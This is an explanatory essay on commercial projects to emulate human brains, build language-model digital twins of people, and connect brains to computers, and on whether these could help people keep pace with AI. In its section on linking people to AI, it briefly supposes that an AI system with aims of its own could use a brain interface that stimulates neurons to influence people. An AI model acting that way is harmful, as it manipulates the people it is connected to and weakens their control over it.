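# The ethics of commercial projects to emulate or enhance individual humans

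## What the projects are and who pays for them

Several companies are trying to copy particular people into computers, and others are trying to enhance living people's abilities by linking their brains to machines. These projects fall into three types that share little technology. Whole brain emulation (emulation for short) means scanning a person's brain and using the scan to build a program that reproduces how the brain works, so that the program behaves as the person would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. A digital twin is a language-model imitation of a particular person's answers and choices, built from interviews or records without any brain data. Companies already sell these in bulk. A brain-computer interface is a device that connects a living brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Only about a hundred people have received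 an implanted one in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

Emulations and twins are both programs made from a biological person. In both cases, the person who was scanned or interviewed is the original, and the program is the copy. An interface makes no copy. Its backers hope it will lead to enhancement, which means raising a living person's mental abilities by technical means.

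### Copying a brain

Neuroscientists use "emulation" more strictly than most people do. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the broadest recent survey of the field, distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation can match what a system does by any means, while an emulation must do so by running the same internal dynamics. By this standard a digital twin is a simulation however good its answers are, because the language model that produces them shares almost nothing with the brain of the person it imitates.

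Brains compute with neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Some incoming signals push a neuron towards firing and others hold it back. When the balance passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, a spike, to the neurons downstream. Reproducing this in software requires knowing which neurons connect to which, how strongly they connect, and the rules by which they compute and change.

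To scan a brain's wiring, technicians fix the brain chemically and either slice it for an electron microscope or swell it with a polymer, to as much as twenty times its size, so that a light microscope can pick out the detail. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes how software then aligns millions of image tiles into a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron through it. People then correct places where the software has wrongly split one neuron or merged two, which takes by far the most labour. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Modellers can estimate the strength of the connection between two neurons by counting the synapses they share. This is a form of destructive scanning because it consumes the tissue and leaves no living brain.

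The rules are harder to get because fixed tissue is no longer active, so researchers have to record living brains and fit models to the recordings. Some rules describe how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes from one millisecond to the next. Others, the update rules, describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to weeks, and learning and memory depend on them. A model without update rules would be a frozen emulation, able to respond but unable to learn. Even the people building emulations have not settled whether a frozen one counts. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum of nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, and timing as fine as spikes, with no requirement for learning. Schons, who led that survey, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, that any viable emulation must also include activity-driven changes in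 wiring. He adds that no existing model meets all his requirements. Partial emulations, which meet neither standard, are working models of some part or principle of the brain and do not amount to a whole person.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is less certain. Untapped Ventures, an investor in the field, puts it at over 100 trillion, while Zanichelli and colleagues leave the entry blank. Researchers have complete connectomes for a roundworm, with about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of a whole brain. Recording neurons is further behind mapping them. No team has yet individually recorded 95% of the neurons of any animal, and in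 the roundworm about half have been recorded.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a cell, so the model did not reproduce any person's actual connections. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle that employs one of the survey's authors, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades.

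Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, has a shorter timeline. It plans to emulate a mouse within two years and a human brain in the long term, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (March 2026). Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, had just announced that Eon had "uploaded" a fruit fly by connecting a simple model of the fly's connectome to a simulated body. He says the model has no rules for changing its synapses and cannot form long-term memories, so it is frozen in the sense above. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) says the goal is to make copies of people that feel like their originals, hold their values, do not fall ill or die, and run fast enough to keep up with AI.

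Eon has raised little money relative to that aim. Untapped Ventures describes a seed round of $3.5 million, led by the technology company Protocol Labs. Schons thinks recent advances in microscopy and automatic tracing could make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 estimate for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of human proofreading alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. Even $100 million is nearly thirty times Eon's seed round, and it would pay only for the map. Untapped Ventures also writes in its announcement as if the mouse brain had already been mapped, but the work it refers to, in which the Allen Institute took a leading part, covered only a portion of the visual cortex. The mouse deadline therefore looks very optimistic unless Eon finds much more money or a much cheaper method.

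Nectome, in Oregon, offers to preserve a person's brain and body after legal death so that someone may later revive or reconstruct the person. It does no emulation itself. Its founders were Michael McCanna and Aurelia Song, who also helped found Eon. The company first drew wide attention in 2018, when MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reported that the founders had obtained an elderly woman's body and begun preserving her brain two and a half hours after she died. This year, IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among about 25 people who had joined a waiting list with a refundable $10,000 deposit.

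Song (2026) reports in *Less Dead* that good preservation has to begin within twelve minutes of death, so two and a half hours now looks far too long. Nectome therefore accepts only planned cases, in which a terminally ill client uses medical aid in dying. The procedure pumps in a fixative that binds the proteins in place, adds chemicals to prevent ice, and ends with storage at −32°C. Nectome takes no position on how revival might happen, and clients can rule out destructive scanning. In March 2026 the company was taking advance payments and hoped to begin preserving people within the year. It has raised its money in small amounts. Harms, in *Nectome*, counts about $2 million in early investment and federal grants, half a million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (a philanthropic funder), and occasional sums from individual investors. Harms knows the company from visiting its laboratory,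 and he has a stake in the outcome because he bought two preservations at the early price of $20,000 each.

### Imitating a person from interviews and records

Developers can build a digital twin of a person without a laboratory. They start with a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, and give it what the person has said, written or done. The model then predicts how that person would answer new questions.

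Simile, of Palo Alto, is the best-funded firm in this business. Its founders include Joon Sung Park, the chief executive, and the computer scientist Percy Liang. The company grew out of Park's 2023 Stanford paper on software agents that mimic daily human life. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks, less than six months after raising $100 million. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026) outlines the method. Simile interviewed 1,000 representative people for two hours each, then worked with the polling company Gallup to add input from a few million more. Customers pay partly by the number of twins they consult. The health company CVS used 400,000 of them to study how to get patients to take their medicine, so most of those twins must be based on less information than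 a two-hour interview provides. Simile claims high accuracy, but the figures are its own.

Its stated goal is to model all eight billion people on earth, but the product it sells is a forecast of how groups of customers will respond. CVS does not need each twin to be a faithful copy of the person it models, provided the errors roughly cancel across the panel. A twin meant to speak or decide for one person would have to match that person much more closely.

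### Linking a living brain to a computer

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. Its surgeons remove a disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The electrodes detect the firing of nearby neurons, a coin-sized device transmits the signals wirelessly, and software translates them into cursor movements. Vance's *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, follows the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years when he received the implant in January 2024. Two years later Neuralink reported 21 participants, and it has opened trials in four countries. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, notes that no regulator has approved the device.

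Those publications also show how far the implants are from enhancement. An able-bodied person with a mouse conveys about 8 to 10 bits of information per second. Several of Neuralink's participants have reached that range, and one has exceeded it. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move their hands, but it only brings them roughly level with able-bodied mouse users. The trials are also producing a lot of data. By the company's count, reported in The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, participants have streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural recordings.

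Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, openly aims to enhance people. Bloomberg Law's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) quotes its goal of connecting people with AI to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". In January 2026, Merge raised $252 million towards this goal from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve. Several of Merge's scientists come from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that explored using ultrasound to read the brain. The sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and reveal changes in blood flow, which closely track neural activity. The Forest team had already detected signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. Infobae points out that Merge has not announced what it will sell or to whom.

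Neuralink has raised far more money than the firms working on copies of people. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists five Neuralink financings totaling $1.24 billion, including $650 million announced in June 2025. It lists $4.32 billion, including commitments, across 31 companies that make implants or related devices.

### A small field with a public past

Eon's seed round and the larger sums known to have reached Nectome total about $6 million. Neuralink alone has raised about two hundred times as much. In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly towards brain emulation in 2025, though they warn that the number is hard to determine. One of the survey's five authors, Philip Shiu, holds shares in Eon, as the survey discloses.

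Flourish is often discussed alongside these projects but doesn't belong with them, because it has no stated plan to copy anybody. It wants to learn from the brain how to build AI that uses far less power, and it plans to fill a laboratory with electron microscopes and study the small repeating circuits of the cortex. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded the company in 2025, and by June 2026 it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reports that about a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos. Some of the best-funded current brain research is therefore meant to improve AI.

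Public money paid for most of the older efforts. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain and published models of parts of a rat brain, the larger ones containing a few million neurons. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They noted that a modeller could choose almost any level of detail, from spiking neurons down to single molecules. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and roughly €1 billion over a decade. These projects produced useful tools and data, but several of their original aims proved harder than expected, as Schons recounts. Private investors have since backed the goal of copying whole people, and Sandberg is among Eon's advisers. Eon's fly, however, still depends on a connectome that academic scientists produced.

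People disagree about whether any of these projects should go ahead. Some hold that humans must copy or enhance themselves to keep pace with AI, while others make a narrower case for digital twins as a cheap way to learn what people think and need. Opponents of emulation research reply that its discoveries will strengthen AI first, or that emulation will arrive too late to help. Much of the disagreement is about whether a copy would keep its original's mind and values and how much computing it would need. The rest is about what a living person can consent to, what anyone would owe the copy, and who would gain power from it.

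## The case for copying or enhancing people so that they keep pace with AI

Supporters of copying or enhancing people worry that the systems AI companies are building may soon do most mental work better and faster than people can, and that people who stay as they are could lose their say over what happens next. Holding AI back would address this more directly, but many of them doubt that anyone will manage it. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that real limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that societies will accept the risk instead, and that people will have to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world. Andregg of Eon similarly describes a few laboratories building systems that nobody can see into while everyone else hopes for the best.

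If governments could slow AI for several decades, most of the urgency would disappear, and copying or enhancing people would have to be justified by its other benefits.

### The argument that a copy is safe because it is human

"Aligned" is the field's word for an AI system that reliably acts on human values. Eon's *Upload the Human*, the company's public pitch, claims that "a digital human is aligned by definition". It also calls uploading the only credible path to an aligned superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person. The pitch leaves out most of the reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied more of it in 2014, and Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, restate his reasons in a long review of how brain science could make AI safer. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

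1. Companies are going to build software that is more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how to make such software share human values.
2. A person's values, memories and moral intuitions depend on how that person's brain works.
3. An emulation reproduces how the brain works, so it has the values of the person it copies.
4. People have long experience of predicting and judging other people, and could use the same skills on an emulation. The emulation would understand them in return.
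5. An emulation is a program, so it can run faster than a brain and accept upgrades until it keeps up with other AI.
6. Emulation needs huge investments in scanning and recording equipment. Outsiders can watch those investments grow, so the world will see emulations coming and have time to prepare.
7. Emulations are therefore a safer way to reach superhuman intelligence than other kinds of AI.

Bostrom contributed the inherited values, the mutual understanding and the slow arrival. The speed and the upgrades come from Eon.

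Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a brilliant program could pursue a worthless or terrible goal. Copying a person seems to avoid this problem, because the intelligence and the goals come from the same brain. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) suggest that human values rest on emotional systems common to all mammals, such as care, play, fear and rage. On their account, humans elaborated these systems with family, group loyalty and storytelling, then reworked them through thousands of years of culture. If that is right, human goals are partly built into the brain's structure, and an accurate scan would capture the inherited emotions along with whatever culture the person had absorbed. However, their position paper reports no experiments, and it proposes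 simulating worms and flies, which is a long way from copying a person.

Eon's "by definition" is too strong. If "aligned" only means having some human's values, then a perfect copy of anyone is aligned, even a copy of a murderer. If it means being safe for others to live with, being human doesn't guarantee it. Mineault and colleagues concede that humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. They add that even choosing an admirable person to copy, such as Gandhi, raises hard questions about identity and values. They prefer to reproduce only selected features of the brain, such as its robust perception and its capacity for cooperation.

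They also find a weakness in each of Bostrom's reasons. People may be unable to follow an emulation that thinks much faster than they do. The values it inherits could include aggression and a desire for power. Crude early emulations could speed up the work on better ones, so the better ones might arrive suddenly after all.

They reply on Bostrom's behalf that an emulation need only be safer than whatever companies would otherwise build. A copied person who went wrong would probably do so for familiar reasons, such as greed or resentment, and people already have moral rules for dealing with those.

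This is a much better argument than Eon's, but its strength depends on the alternative to copying people. Bostrom was writing before today's language models, which learn from human writing and take instructions in plain language. They are less alien than the machines he had in mind, so the advantage of copying a person is probably smaller than it looked in 2014. Andregg's complaint that AI systems are opaque also applies to emulations, since nobody can read a person's intentions from their 86 billion neurons. Mineault and colleagues hope that tools for inspecting AI systems might one day work on emulations, but they call this speculative. There is also still very little evidence on whether a copy would keep the original person's values.

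Parts of Eon's plan also conflict with the safety argument. The company promises digital minds that "upgrade at will", but the reason for trusting a copy was its ordinary humanity, and every upgrade takes it further from the person it was copied from. Eon also wants uploading to become cheap quickly. It aims to charge terminal patients and early adopters $7 million each in the second year of its plan, with the price falling to $600,000 in the fourth year and $100,000 in the sixth. Bostrom's hope that uploading would arrive slowly and visibly depended on the work being expensive, so the world would get little warning if Eon hit its targets.

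Eon is very unlikely to hit its speed and price targets. It says it scans one cubic millimetre of tissue a month and that the rate is rising. A human brain is about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, and the plan allows four months per person, so Eon would have to scan about 325,000 times faster than it does now. The most optimistic estimate in Mineault and colleagues' review is that mapping a human brain's wiring will cost under $1 billion within ten years. Eon's opening price is less than a hundredth of that figure.

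### Other uses for a copied brain

Eon describes solving death as a side effect, since a terminal patient could in principle continue as software after the scan. There is a separate dispute about whether the patient would survive or only leave behind a program with their memories. The answer matters a great deal to anyone thinking of paying for the scan.

The medical case is more modest and easier to defend. Researchers could switch off one type of cell in an emulated brain, watch what happens, restore it and try another, which they cannot do in a patient. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons argues that the main attraction of an emulation is that it is as easy to alter as any other program but stays close to real biology. Scientists could therefore run some experiments in software before they try them in living brains, for example in mental health research. Sarma and colleagues add that a simulated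 nervous system is more useful with a simulated body attached. Researchers could then see how an antipsychotic or an epilepsy drug changes the simulated animal's behaviour, which is easier to interpret than neural data.

Models of flies, mice and pieces of human cortex would deliver much of the medical benefit, and none of it requires copying a whole person, so it lends only weak support to a company that aims to upload people. Schons first took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but he says he is now less certain of that benefit because AI is advancing so fast.

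The most direct answer to the worry about AI would be to copy a few trusted people and have them do urgent work, such as research on AI safety. Copying an emulated scientist would take very little time compared with the decades it takes to educate a new one. A hundred copies of one good researcher, each running ten times as fast as a brain, would do a thousand researcher-years of work in a year. Colleagues who knew the original would have some idea how far to trust the copies. Whoever chose the researcher and owned the computers would gain a lot of power.

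Andregg supports the hope that emulations will run fast by pointing out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because a program needs a great many transistor operations to imitate one neuron. The Fudan team's simplified model needed 14,000 graphics chips and still ran 120 times slower than a real brain.

About thirty researchers met near Oxford in 2023 to consider whether emulation could arrive in time to make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a way to produce software intelligence that is aligned simply because it comes from human brains. The organisers attached three conditions. AI must not overtake people extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up must not create new risks. Mineault and colleagues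 cite a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also as the least feasible.

### The case for linking people to AI

Enhancement would leave people in their own bodies and give them a closer connection to machines. Its best-known advocates are Altman and Musk.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman's 2017 blog post "The Merge", in which he wrote that humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.) Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reports that he also wrote in the post that the merge had already begun, with phones, social media and search engines. In June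 2025, TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* covered another of his essays, in which he still described the merge as a slow process. On this view, anyone who uses an AI assistant has already merged a little, and the practical question is how much a brain interface would add.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that computing becomes more powerful and useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want. A brain interface would be the next step after the keyboard and the touchscreen, with AI working out what the user intends from weak and noisy signals. OpenAI is hardly a neutral judge, since it has invested in Merge Labs and its chief executive is a co-founder. Merge hopes to avoid putting implants into brain tissue by using molecules and ultrasound, and says in a post quoted by Observer that it is thinking "in decades rather than years". That may be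 realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people need the interface to keep up with AI. Bloomberg Law reports that many in Silicon Valley expect people to be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains, which would be hard on anyone who could not afford to.

Musk argues more specifically that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines. In September 2026 he told China's state broadcaster that people can transmit at most about 100 bits of information a second (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), while computers exchange a trillion. *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he compared such an AI communicating with a human to a human talking to a tree. Even an AI that is friendly and willing to serve people, he says, has to find out what they want. They can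 only tell it slowly, so it must either wait for them or act on guesses. A faster link would let people give it more guidance.

This makes sense, but it assumes that the AI is already friendly. A fast connection doesn't give anyone control over a system with other aims, and if the connection can also stimulate the brain, that system could use it to influence people. The connection also wouldn't put people on equal terms with AI. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk forecasts rates of 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) within five years. A machine that exchanged a trillion bits a second would still be a million times faster than that. The realistic hope is that a better link would let people supervise AI well enough, much as a manager can run a department full of people who know more than the manager does.

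Little evidence supports that hope so far. At the 2023 workshop, one group won a $1,000 grant to start mapping the ways brain interfaces could help with AI safety. The group observed that most of these approaches were untested.

Truthdig's critic objects that merging with AI would itself end humanity, since it would leave no humans as we now understand the word. Whether that is true depends on how much of a person the merge replaces. Arbaugh is as human with his implant as he was without it, but the objection would be harder to dismiss for a mind that had become mostly software.

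### How an interface reads the brain and writes to it

In Neuralink's implant, a chip detects the spikes that reach each electrode, and software counts them over windows of a few hundredths of a second. The software has to learn which intended movements these counts correspond to. During training, the user watches a target on a screen and tries to follow it with a hand, even if the hand can't move. Neurons in the motor cortex still respond to the attempt, and each tends to fire more for some directions than for others. The software soon has thousands of examples that pair a pattern of spikes with an intended movement, and it uses them to fit a model, called a decoder, that predicts the movement from the spikes.

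From then on, the decoder turns each new set of counts into a cursor movement, and the user sees the result and corrects it. According to Tesla Mag's summary of Neuralink's account, within minutes users stop thinking about their hand and the cursor goes where they want.

Decoding speech relies more on AI. The user tries to talk, the decoder estimates which speech sounds fit the brain signals, and a language model then picks the most likely words. The language model removes many errors, but some of the output is then a guess based on what people usually say.

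Electrodes reach very little of the brain. Aleph, a company building an alternative, estimates in its post *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph maps blood flow with ultrasound, as Forest Neurotech did, and says the physics would allow a million separate readings across the brain. In June 2026 it published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. Imaging vessels is still some way from reading thoughts, and blood flow responds over seconds, far more slowly than neurons fire.

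Neuralink has patented an alternative to its threads, which displace tissue wherever they are inserted. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports that the patent, issued in November, covers an interface made of living neurons. The patent does not show that anyone has made the idea work. Surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on top of the cortex, and the cells would grow into the tissue below. A camera or electrodes would record the cells' activity, and light would stimulate them.

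Writing to the brain means making neurons fire, usually with small electric currents. Neuralink designed its second product, Blindsight, to send visual data straight to a blind person's visual cortex. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reported that the company expected the first Blindsight patient by the end of 2026. Restoring some sight this way would be a remarkable medical result, but nobody knows how to write a fact, a skill or an AI's answer into a brain, which is what many people picture when they hear about merging with AI.

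### What implants have achieved so far

Researchers often measure cursor control with a grid of squares. The user has to select whichever square lights up. If there are N squares, and the user makes C correct selections and W wrong ones in t seconds, the usual score is:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct selection counts for nearly 10 bits, so a score of 10 bits per second means about one correct selection per second, after subtracting mistakes.

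Scores have risen quickly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* gives 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for the three people in a 2017 Stanford study. Arbaugh reached 9.51 in 2024, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. Only about 15% of his electrodes were working, because some threads had pulled out of place. A later participant passed 10 in his first week, slightly better than most able-bodied people manage with a mouse.

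These are small, early trials in people with severe paralysis. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes the British one, in which surgeons in London operated on seven people in late 2025 to test the device's safety and how well it works. Neuralink last confirmed its total in January 2026, when it reported 21 participants. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a retailer's blog post, puts the number at 26 by June, but Neuralink had not confirmed it. The performance figures also come from Neuralink, and the highest are for its best users.

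Words per minute are easier to compare with everyday life. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* covers a study by BrainGate, an academic consortium, in which two people who could not move their limbs typed on a standard keyboard layout. *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neuro, describes how a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Some Neuralink participants have typed by matching letters to imagined finger movements. The error rates below warrant some caution because they come from Live in the Future, a blog that credits the Stanford study to the wrong university.

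| Method | People | Words per minute | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting | 1 | 18 | 5.9% of characters | Live in the Future |
| Attempted typing (BrainGate) | 2 | up to 22 | no wrong words in 81% of test blocks | Scientific American; Live in the Future |
| Imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | some of 21 | up to 40 | – | Tesla Mag |
| Attempted speech (Stanford) | 1 | 62 | 23.8% of words | Stanford's Wu Tsai Neuro; Live in the Future |
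| Ordinary typing, no implant | – | about 40 | – | common estimate |
| Ordinary conversation | – | about 150 | – | common estimate |

The results vary more than the top speeds suggest. One of BrainGate's two participants, who has ALS and cannot speak at all, managed 47 characters a minute, or about nine words. The Stanford participant could use a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but nearly one word in four came out wrong, which leaves roughly 47 correct words a minute. These are wonderful results for people who have lost the use of their hands or voice, but a healthy person can already dictate to an AI assistant at 150 words a minute without surgery.

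No device has made a healthy person more capable than a person with a keyboard and an AI assistant. Neuralink's trials could not have shown such a gain, because everyone in them has a serious illness or injury. Its president, DJ Seo, hopes an otherwise healthy person will receive the implant by 2030, according to IBTimes UK. Musk concedes that present devices fall far short of the high-bandwidth link he wants and mostly show that the technology is feasible, according to 凤凰网.

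### The brain's own speed

The main objection to enhancement is that the link between brain and computer may not be what slows people down. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) builds on a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who compared tasks as different as typing, perception and memory. In nearly all of them, people seemed to handle about 10 bits a second. The figure counts only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard.

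A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. By the same calculation, a person talking at 150 words a minute conveys about 12. Musk's figure of 100 bits a second is far higher than either.

The best implant scores fall in the same range as the mouse, the keyboard and the voice, as we would expect if deciding what to do next were the slow step. Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits a second with most of his electrodes not working. Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants, but its published speeds are only slightly above 10 bits a second. Comparisons between people with different injuries are weak evidence, and a test that uses a grid of squares may not fully measure the benefit of a better signal. Still,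 these results give no sign that speed rises in proportion to the number of electrodes.

One company's figures suggest that brain implants already have more capacity than people can use. Paradromics reports that its implant carried more than 200 bits a second in a benchmark test, 10 to 20 times the rates in the Neuralink and BrainGate trials. The test measured how much the device could decode about the state of a brain, and Paradromics warns that the result will not apply directly to other uses. A user who can make only 10 bits' worth of choices a second would leave most of that capacity unused.

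The best reply is that although deliberate choice is slow, the brain holds much more than choices. Aleph's post describes MindEye, a system that uses MRI scans of brain activity to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at, such as a street market or a wading bird. Describing the same picture in words could take minutes. If an interface could pick up mental images, doubts and reactions as they occurred, an AI assistant could learn what a person meant before they spelled it out. OpenAI's talk of interpreting intent suggests a similar idea. People might then guide AI much better without making choices any faster than they do now.

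This is a serious possibility, but MindEye reads what people see, which is easier than reading what they imagine or intend, and it needs a scanner too large to wear. Keeping people in charge of AI also means having them judge its proposals and approve or reject them, which is a slow, deliberate choice. An assistant that knew someone's reactions well might ask fewer and better questions. That person would still have to understand the questions, and an interface that only reads the brain would not help them do that faster.

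Experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could switch on a user's working electrodes in stages and see whether the rate of correct, deliberate choices keeps climbing well past 10 bits a second or levels off. To test enhancement itself, they would need to give healthy volunteers the same AI assistant and demanding task, give a randomly chosen half a brain interface as well, and compare the results. Brain surgery on healthy people would be hard to justify, so this trial may have to wait for a device that works from outside the skull.

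## The case for simulating people from interviews and records

Governments and large companies make decisions that affect millions of people, and they often learn how people will respond only after a decision has taken effect. If they could first test it on digital twins, or simulated people, they could drop bad ideas before anyone had to live with them. This argument doesn't depend on AI overtaking people, and digital twins involve no surgery or brain scan.

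The Next Web's report quotes Park, Simile's chief executive, as saying, "If you're able to simulate the world, you can basically test out countless interventions." Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026) describes Simile's ambition to simulate everything from product launches to public policy, and some clients already use it to forecast lawsuits. The same tool could help someone find the most manipulative message as easily as the most helpful one, so its effects depend heavily on who controls it.

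### What CVS does with its twins

CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, a white paper on the company's work with Simile, describes one use of simulated people by CVS, which runs pharmacies across the United States. The company already knew that patients who have a better experience at the pharmacy are more likely to take their medicine, but not which parts of the experience matter most. To find out, its researchers gave their "agentic twins" a series of forced trade-offs. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly ranked highest, ahead of easy refills and convenient pickup. The researchers then asked the twins of patients who skip their medicine what got in the way, and the answers included confusing instructions and worry about the timing of refills. CVS says the work took hours instead of the usual weeks.

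Twins can also spare people some unpleasant research. Patients in a study may have to relive a bad illness or admit to something they are ashamed of, and nobody suffers when a twin answers instead. Twins can also stand in for patients who are hard to reach. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026) gives the example of people with weakened immune systems.

The white paper recommends using twins to choose which ideas deserve a real trial and leaving high-stakes decisions to live studies. This limit is sensible because a live study will catch a bad idea that the twins liked. But a good idea that they rejected never reaches a live study, so nobody discovers the mistake.

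Srikant Narasimhan, who runs customer research at CVS, made a bolder claim to IT Brew, saying that the twins reveal why people act as well as what they will do. The main studies of twins compare their answers and choices with those of real people, but don't check the reasons the twins give. A language model can give a plausible reason for almost anything, so CVS would be wise to ask some real patients about those confusing instructions.

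### How developers build a twin

Much of the published detail comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study that began before Simile existed. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project, covering the person's childhood, education and family, as well as issues such as policing. Software transcribed the answers, and a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. The average transcript was 6,491 words long.

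To question a twin, the researchers' software gives a language model the whole interview transcript, an instruction to imitate the person interviewed, and a question with its possible answers. The model then picks an answer. The software doesn't change the model itself, so the same model can answer as a thousand different people, depending on which transcript it receives.

The model gets its answers in at least two ways. Sometimes the person has already given the answer while talking about something else, and sometimes the model infers it by combining what the person said with general knowledge. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relies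 on what similar people tend to say.

Developers can also train the model further on records of what people say and do. This changes the model itself and should make it better at predicting people in general. *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that Simile spent seven months training its model on recorded conversations, business meetings and data from published experiments on behaviour. CVS adds its own records, including old surveys and customer support calls.

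CVS's twins draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people, or only about seven per person. CVS may have other data on these customers, but we can't infer from the Stanford results how accurate its twins are.

### The study of 1,052 people

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, race, region, education and politics. After the interview, the participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then gave the twins the same questions, games and experiments.

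The repeat session matters because people don't always agree with themselves. On the General Social Survey, participants gave the same answer the second time 81.25% of the time. Their twins matched the original answers 68.85% of the time, and random guessing would have matched 27%. The study's main measure divides the twin's score by the person's:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

This is the source of the well-known claim that twins are 85% accurate, but it doesn't mean they get 85 answers in 100 right. If a person repeats 80 of their 100 answers, a twin with a normalised accuracy of 85% gets 0.85 × 80 = 68 right. If the person repeats only 60, a twin with the same normalised score gets 51 right.

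Dividing by self-consistency is a fair way to measure how well the method works, since no twin can be expected to predict answers that people give almost at random. But all 32 errors still affect anyone who relies on the twin.

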